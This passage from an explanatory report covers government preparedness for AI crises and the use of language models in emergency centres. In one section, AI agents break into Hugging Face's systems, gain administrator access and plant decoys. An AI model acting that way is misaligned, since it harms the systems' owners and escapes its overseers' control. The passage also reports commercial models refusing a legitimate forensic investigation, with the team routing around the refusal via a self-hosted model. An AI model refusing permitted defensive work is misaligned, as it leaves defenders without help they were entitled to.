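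Governments also have to ask one another for help, since a company cannot negotiate with China about locking down networks. Chatham House, a British research institute, expects that improvising a response from scratch would be too slow in an AI crisis. It recommends that international institutions keep ready-made measures for particular situations, so governments don't need to agree on a comprehensive treaty first.

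In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) developed a method for working out what a government should have ready. To avoid predicting which crisis is most likely, they collected varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They define a capability as an action paired with a target, such as containing the deployment of a model.

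Raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each pairing of a capability with a scenario. Does the crisis call for this capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They also score the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then choose its own decision rule, such as counting only capabilities with few side effects or only those that would help in the worst scenarios.

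The full exercise would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios. In the pilot, the research team rated 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice. Two forms of coordination, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under most decision rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright. Containing deployment ranked first under that rule, meeting the standard in 32 per cent of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions met it in 4 per cent. Coordination may therefore be useful in nearly every scenario but seldom end the crisis itself.

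Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right, and the chances were independent (both assumptions are invented), it would get all 12 right only 28 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it would get all 12 right 89 per cent of the time.

These results are very provisional. The raters belonged to the team that designed the method, and with so few ratings, one rater's broad idea of "necessary" could account for much of the figure of 12. Including the other 52 capabilities or using different scenarios could change the ranking. Mengesha and colleagues treat the ranking as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration. Their method identifies what a government should have ready, but not what should trigger its use. They recommend choosing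 a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance, which would save time even if the ranking changed.

### Who decides, how fast, and what if nobody answers?

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write and practise escalation protocols and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

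*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for action, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They depended on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow.

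China has placed AI within its existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 set out four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. They call for AI service providers to monitor continuously and act swiftly. Zhang and colleagues expect companies to suspend dangerous models and computing providers to cut off hardware, so the first decisions would be made well below the national leadership. They think much technical work remains.

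The United States has a general plan for cyber emergencies, with a draft update from December 2024. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, describes its six levels of severity, the highest of which means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives. With shared levels, people don't have to argue about terms, but someone still has to decide which level applies. Proposals in California and Congress would have allowed emergency shutdowns of AI systems, but none was law in November 2026. Bureau of AI objected in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that the proposals didn't define what would trigger a shutdown.

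Most deadlines in reporting laws are long. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of 24 hours in California for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and 72 hours in New York from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Reports submitted on these timetables can help governments limit later damage and learn from an incident, but would often come too late to stop it.

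| Plan or exercise | Who decides | How fast | If they cannot be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers | People in advance, by setting the condition | Immediately | The stop needs nobody, but a restart does |
| Gruetzemacher's escalation | More senior leaders for each harsher step | As fast as they can authorize it | Perhaps a shutdown by default, in extreme cases |
| Somani and colleagues' recommendations | Developers first, with government coordination | Rapid containment, but the thresholds are still to be agreed | Unclear |
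| Chinese guidelines | The company providing the service, at first | "Swiftly" | Unclear |
| Power cut to an American data centre | The operator, or a court if the operator refuses | Too slow to rely on | A court order, which takes time |
| European exercises | Officials playing a cabinet | Slowed by debate about what was happening | Not tested |
| RAND's American exercises | Players in the role of the president's advisers | A week in the story before they knew the attacker | Not tested |

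The last column is the least developed. Exercises gather the decision makers in a room before they begin, so they don't test whether a duty officer can reach a minister early on a Sunday morning. Gruetzemacher raises the problem and notes that there may need to be a protocol that defaults to a shutdown if nobody can reach the people who control infrastructure. But that protocol would apply to the most destructive measures, so a failed phone line could cause a disaster. For milder measures, it would be safer to name a deputy in advance and let that person act after a fixed number of minutes.

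Organizations could find some of these gaps before a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state how they would respond to given scenarios, what would trigger each response and what resources they would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and might discover, for instance, that a developer is relying on a cloud provider to disconnect a runaway system within minutes, while the provider intends to wait for a court order.

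## Can AI tools relieve the people at the top?

Language models, the software behind chatbots, can read much faster than any duty officer. In a crisis centre, they could take over several jobs that staff now do after a report arrives and before the director decides.

In the flooded county, a model could first sort messages by category and urgency, then merge duplicates. During Hurricane Katrina, one agency's report of a broken levee quoted the Weather Service, and software that compared the two reports might have shown staff that they had one source instead of two. But a careless merge could also have combined reports of breaches on two canals into one. Translation would let staff read a call for help in a language nobody in the room speaks, though a mistranslated street name could send a boat to the wrong place.

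The next job is to summarize what remains. *Multi-Stakeholder Disaster Insights from Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that drafts disaster reports for the police and includes a chatbot, so an officer can ask, for example, how many houses have burned without reading the whole report. A tool could also flag contradictions. If an official is about to report that the levees have held, it might warn them that the Coast Guard has just reported a breach.

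Finally, a model could draft options, such as two ways of dividing the pumps. This is riskier because the director may never think of a third way, and because comparing options requires understanding cause and effect. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) describes using AI to deal with technical failures as an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Palcuie found the AI excellent at reading logs but still poor at telling a cause from a coincidence.

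### How Hugging Face used AI to investigate an AI attack

Hugging Face used some of these tools when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. A language model was already sorting the company's security alerts, most of which are harmless. Hugging Face says links between the alerts the model picked out exposed the intrusion.

The sorting worked less well than that suggests. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later technical report, explains that several monitoring systems picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts got too low a priority and nobody connected them while the attack was going on. The agents were inside for about two days before the security team cut them off.

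AI was more useful in the investigation. While stopping the attack, the team recovered a log of the agents' actions from an outside machine they had used as a base. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Even after this grouping, an analyst spending a minute on each cluster would have needed 13 eight-hour days. Much of the material was also encrypted. According to noze, a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after reproducing the key.

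AI agents reconstructed the timeline of the break-in, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days, though it did not time a manual investigation. The log became available only as the team was shutting the attackers out, so reading it quickly shortened the investigation but not the break-in.

#### When a supplier's model refuses

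The team had first sent the evidence to commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of working attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

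In March and Simon's terms, the investigation was an exception to the providers' rule, but only the providers could grant one, so Hugging Face's leaders could not overrule the refusal. Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against safeguards. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. It has since joined OpenAI's trusted access programme for cyber defence, which may prevent some refusals but covers only one supplier.

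A model running on a supplier's servers also needs a working connection, and Louisiana's parishes lost their communications on the first morning of Katrina. Running a model locally takes powerful computers, electricity and people to maintain it, which would be hard for a county with one part-time emergency manager to provide.

An AI incident adds another difficulty because the AI tool's supplier may be involved. When Hugging Face began its investigation, it did not know which company's model had attacked it, so it might have unknowingly sent the evidence to the company responsible. A government that orders a dangerous model shut down might also disable the tool its own crisis centre uses.

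### Sorting messages by urgency

*DispatchMAS* (2025) reports that in early studies of emergency calls, models' urgency ratings agreed moderately to strongly with paramedics' decisions. Later tests, mostly on medical cases, show more clearly where models make errors.

Written rules seem to greatly improve how well AI tools judge urgency. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested a system that applies explicit medical rules, and the system chose the right level of urgency in 98 per cent of 50 scenarios. Two earlier methods, which relied on what the model had learned in training, were right in 70 and 58 per cent with the same underlying model. A crisis centre might therefore gain more from writing down what counts as urgent than from buying a better model. But rules work for cases that somebody foresaw, and most cases that reach the top are unforeseen.

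Many of the errors are false alarms. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 786 wrong ratings, of which 763 were too urgent and 23 were not urgent enough. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overrate urgency more overall. Overrating is usually the safer mistake for a single patient, but in a queue it makes everyone else wait longer.

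Other systems make the opposite mistake. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) simulated an outpatient department with 368 patients. The model took about three seconds per patient, cost $1.58 in total and recognized 12 of the 13 critical cases. But among the 248 patients without a medical history on file, it matched the expected rating in only 69 per cent of cases and rated 24.6 per cent too low. Most of those were medium-urgency cases rated as low, which may not matter much in a clinic but would matter more to a flood crew waiting behind a few hundred other messages.

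*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in a conversation between a nurse and a patient, and found that information given after the patient's first complaint did not improve the models' ratings. This is a more worrying weakness for crisis work. If a crew reports water in a basement and mentions half an hour later that the water is muddy, the second message may be the one that shows the embankment is failing.

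AI tools are safer to introduce first for emergency call centre work that can wait, such as reviewing the quality of past calls. *LogiDebrief* (2025) studied these reviews at an American 911 centre. Each review took staff 11.5 minutes on average, and backlogs delayed the lessons. Language models could do some of this work, but they did worse as calls became more complex and involved more procedures.

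### Reports that look finished

*A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that writes situation reports from official documents and news. The system splits each document into short passages and groups those with similar meanings. For each group, a model writes questions that a relief worker might ask, such as how many people lack clean water. The system then searches the documents for answers, attaches citations and summarizes the results.

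Decostanzi and colleagues tested an AI system on 1,117 documents about 13 disasters and conflicts. Reviewers checked 983 claims and found that the cited passages fully supported 76 per cent and partly supported another 6 per cent. About 3 per cent of citations involved invented content. The system sometimes reported that its sources gave no clear answer, then produced a speculative one.

A report cost less than two dollars to produce, but nobody measured how much time it saved a human author. If a report contained 40 claims, about nine would lack full support at the study's error rate, and the reader would not know which. The citations make it possible to check every claim, but at a minute each this would take 40 minutes.

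Three of the four experts who ranked this system against two others preferred it, although none of the three scored especially well for reliability. One of the other systems, SmartBook, produced shorter reports that experts found easier to use. This was partly because it discarded any group of only two documents, which removed a substantial part of the evidence. If only two districts in the flooded county reported muddy water below an embankment, SmartBook would discard both reports, even though they were the most important news of the day.

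Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 261 machine-written reports, drafted from Twitter posts, with 121 reports by humanitarian organizations. Kumar listed 15 kinds of information that professional reports contain, such as casualties, funding and blocked roads, and used other models to judge how fully each report covered them. For Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, the best group of machine reports scored 0.827 out of 1, about the same as the professional reports' 0.821, but three other AI judges rated the professional reports higher.

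The machine reports did much worse on figures. In the three disasters with the most data, they contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of those figures never appeared in the posts, so a better model could not have found them. Kumar used a small sample of English-language posts, and a government centre would have better sources. Still, the result shows that a report can have something under every heading and lack most of the facts.

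The machine reports were also less likely to give their date, their issuing organization and the authority behind them. This held for all five disasters and every AI judge. Without a date, a minister cannot tell how old the news is. The list of 15 also had no item for doubt. Professional reports marked some figures as unconfirmed, but the model that analysed them labelled this in so many different ways that no single label was common enough to make the list. A model that follows such a template has no heading for doubt, so the template itself leads to uncertainty absorption.

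Buyers may not notice these faults. BERTScore, a standard automatic measure, compares the meaning of machine-written and human-written text. In Kumar's tests, reports that scored higher on it tended to be less complete. Kumar suggests testing tools on past emergencies instead, by checking their figures against official reports from the same day.

### Earlier tools that added to the load

Roberts, Misra and Tang, in *Crisis Governance, Emergency Management, and the Digital Revolution*, review how e-mail, smartphones and social media affected emergency offices. These tools gave managers more information but also more distraction, more overload and conflicting demands. The public came to expect instant answers from offices organized for slower, more hierarchical work.

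After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, residents sent more requests for help by mobile phone than responders could filter, and responders felt too overwhelmed to judge what they were reading. In a survey of American county emergency managers, respondents spent 50 hours a week online, almost a fifth of it on e-mail. Those who felt more overloaded were also more stressed, and the more stressed respondents tended to dislike thinking deeply. The sample was small, and the survey cannot show which came first. Similarly, hospital emergency doctors in one study made fewer firm diagnoses when they handled more patients at once, and more patients came back within a day.

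Roberts and colleagues see some promise in tools that combine data, for example by turning many river-gauge readings into one picture of flood risk. Such tools might help inexperienced staff most. But the review also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It recommends checklists, exercises, more staff and protected time for careful thought.

Language models could repeat the Haitian problem inside government, because organizations can easily produce many more reports when each costs two dollars. If 20 organizations each sent the county a machine-written update every hour, and each update took five minutes to read, an official would have 100 minutes of reading every hour. The county could have another model summarize the updates, but that adds another step where doubts can be left out. Extra summaries can also hurt by themselves, as they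 did for the Belgian coordinators who were already receiving every message.

Attackers can also add to the information overload. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, most of their actions failed, but investigators still had to sort through them. The company observed that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" (Fortune, 2026).

### From reading to approving

Whether a tool relieves the director depends on whose time it saves. In an invented example, 15 cases reach the county's centre each hour. Five analysts each spend half an hour reading the reports on a case and preparing it, and the director then needs five minutes to approve a decision. A new tool makes the analysts' reading ten times faster.

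| | Cases the analysts can prepare per hour | Cases the director can settle per hour | Decisions per hour | Where the backlog grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 12 | 10 | With the analysts, by 5 an hour |
| With the tool | 100 | 12 | 12 | With the director, by 3 an hour |
| With the tool, and a one-minute check by the director | 100 | 10 | 10 | With the director, by 5 an hour |

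Reading ten times faster produces only 20 per cent more decisions, and the queue moves from the analysts to the director. If the director spends an extra minute checking each summary, the gain disappears. To keep up with 15 cases an hour, the director would have to settle each in less than four minutes, and might do so by trusting the summaries without checking them.

The result is very different if the director does the reading. If reading takes four of the five minutes and approving takes one, a tool that reads ten times faster cuts the total to 1.4 minutes, so the director could settle about 43 cases an hour instead of 12. Ministers who spend their evenings on long situation reports might benefit a lot if the summaries are accurate enough to need little checking.

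The analysts could also use their spare time to check the summaries against the original reports before the director sees them, which would save the director the extra minute. Or the county could send the prepared cases to the district leaders and let them settle half. The director would then receive 7.5 cases an hour, and by the queueing formula each would take 24 minutes on average, even with the one-minute check.
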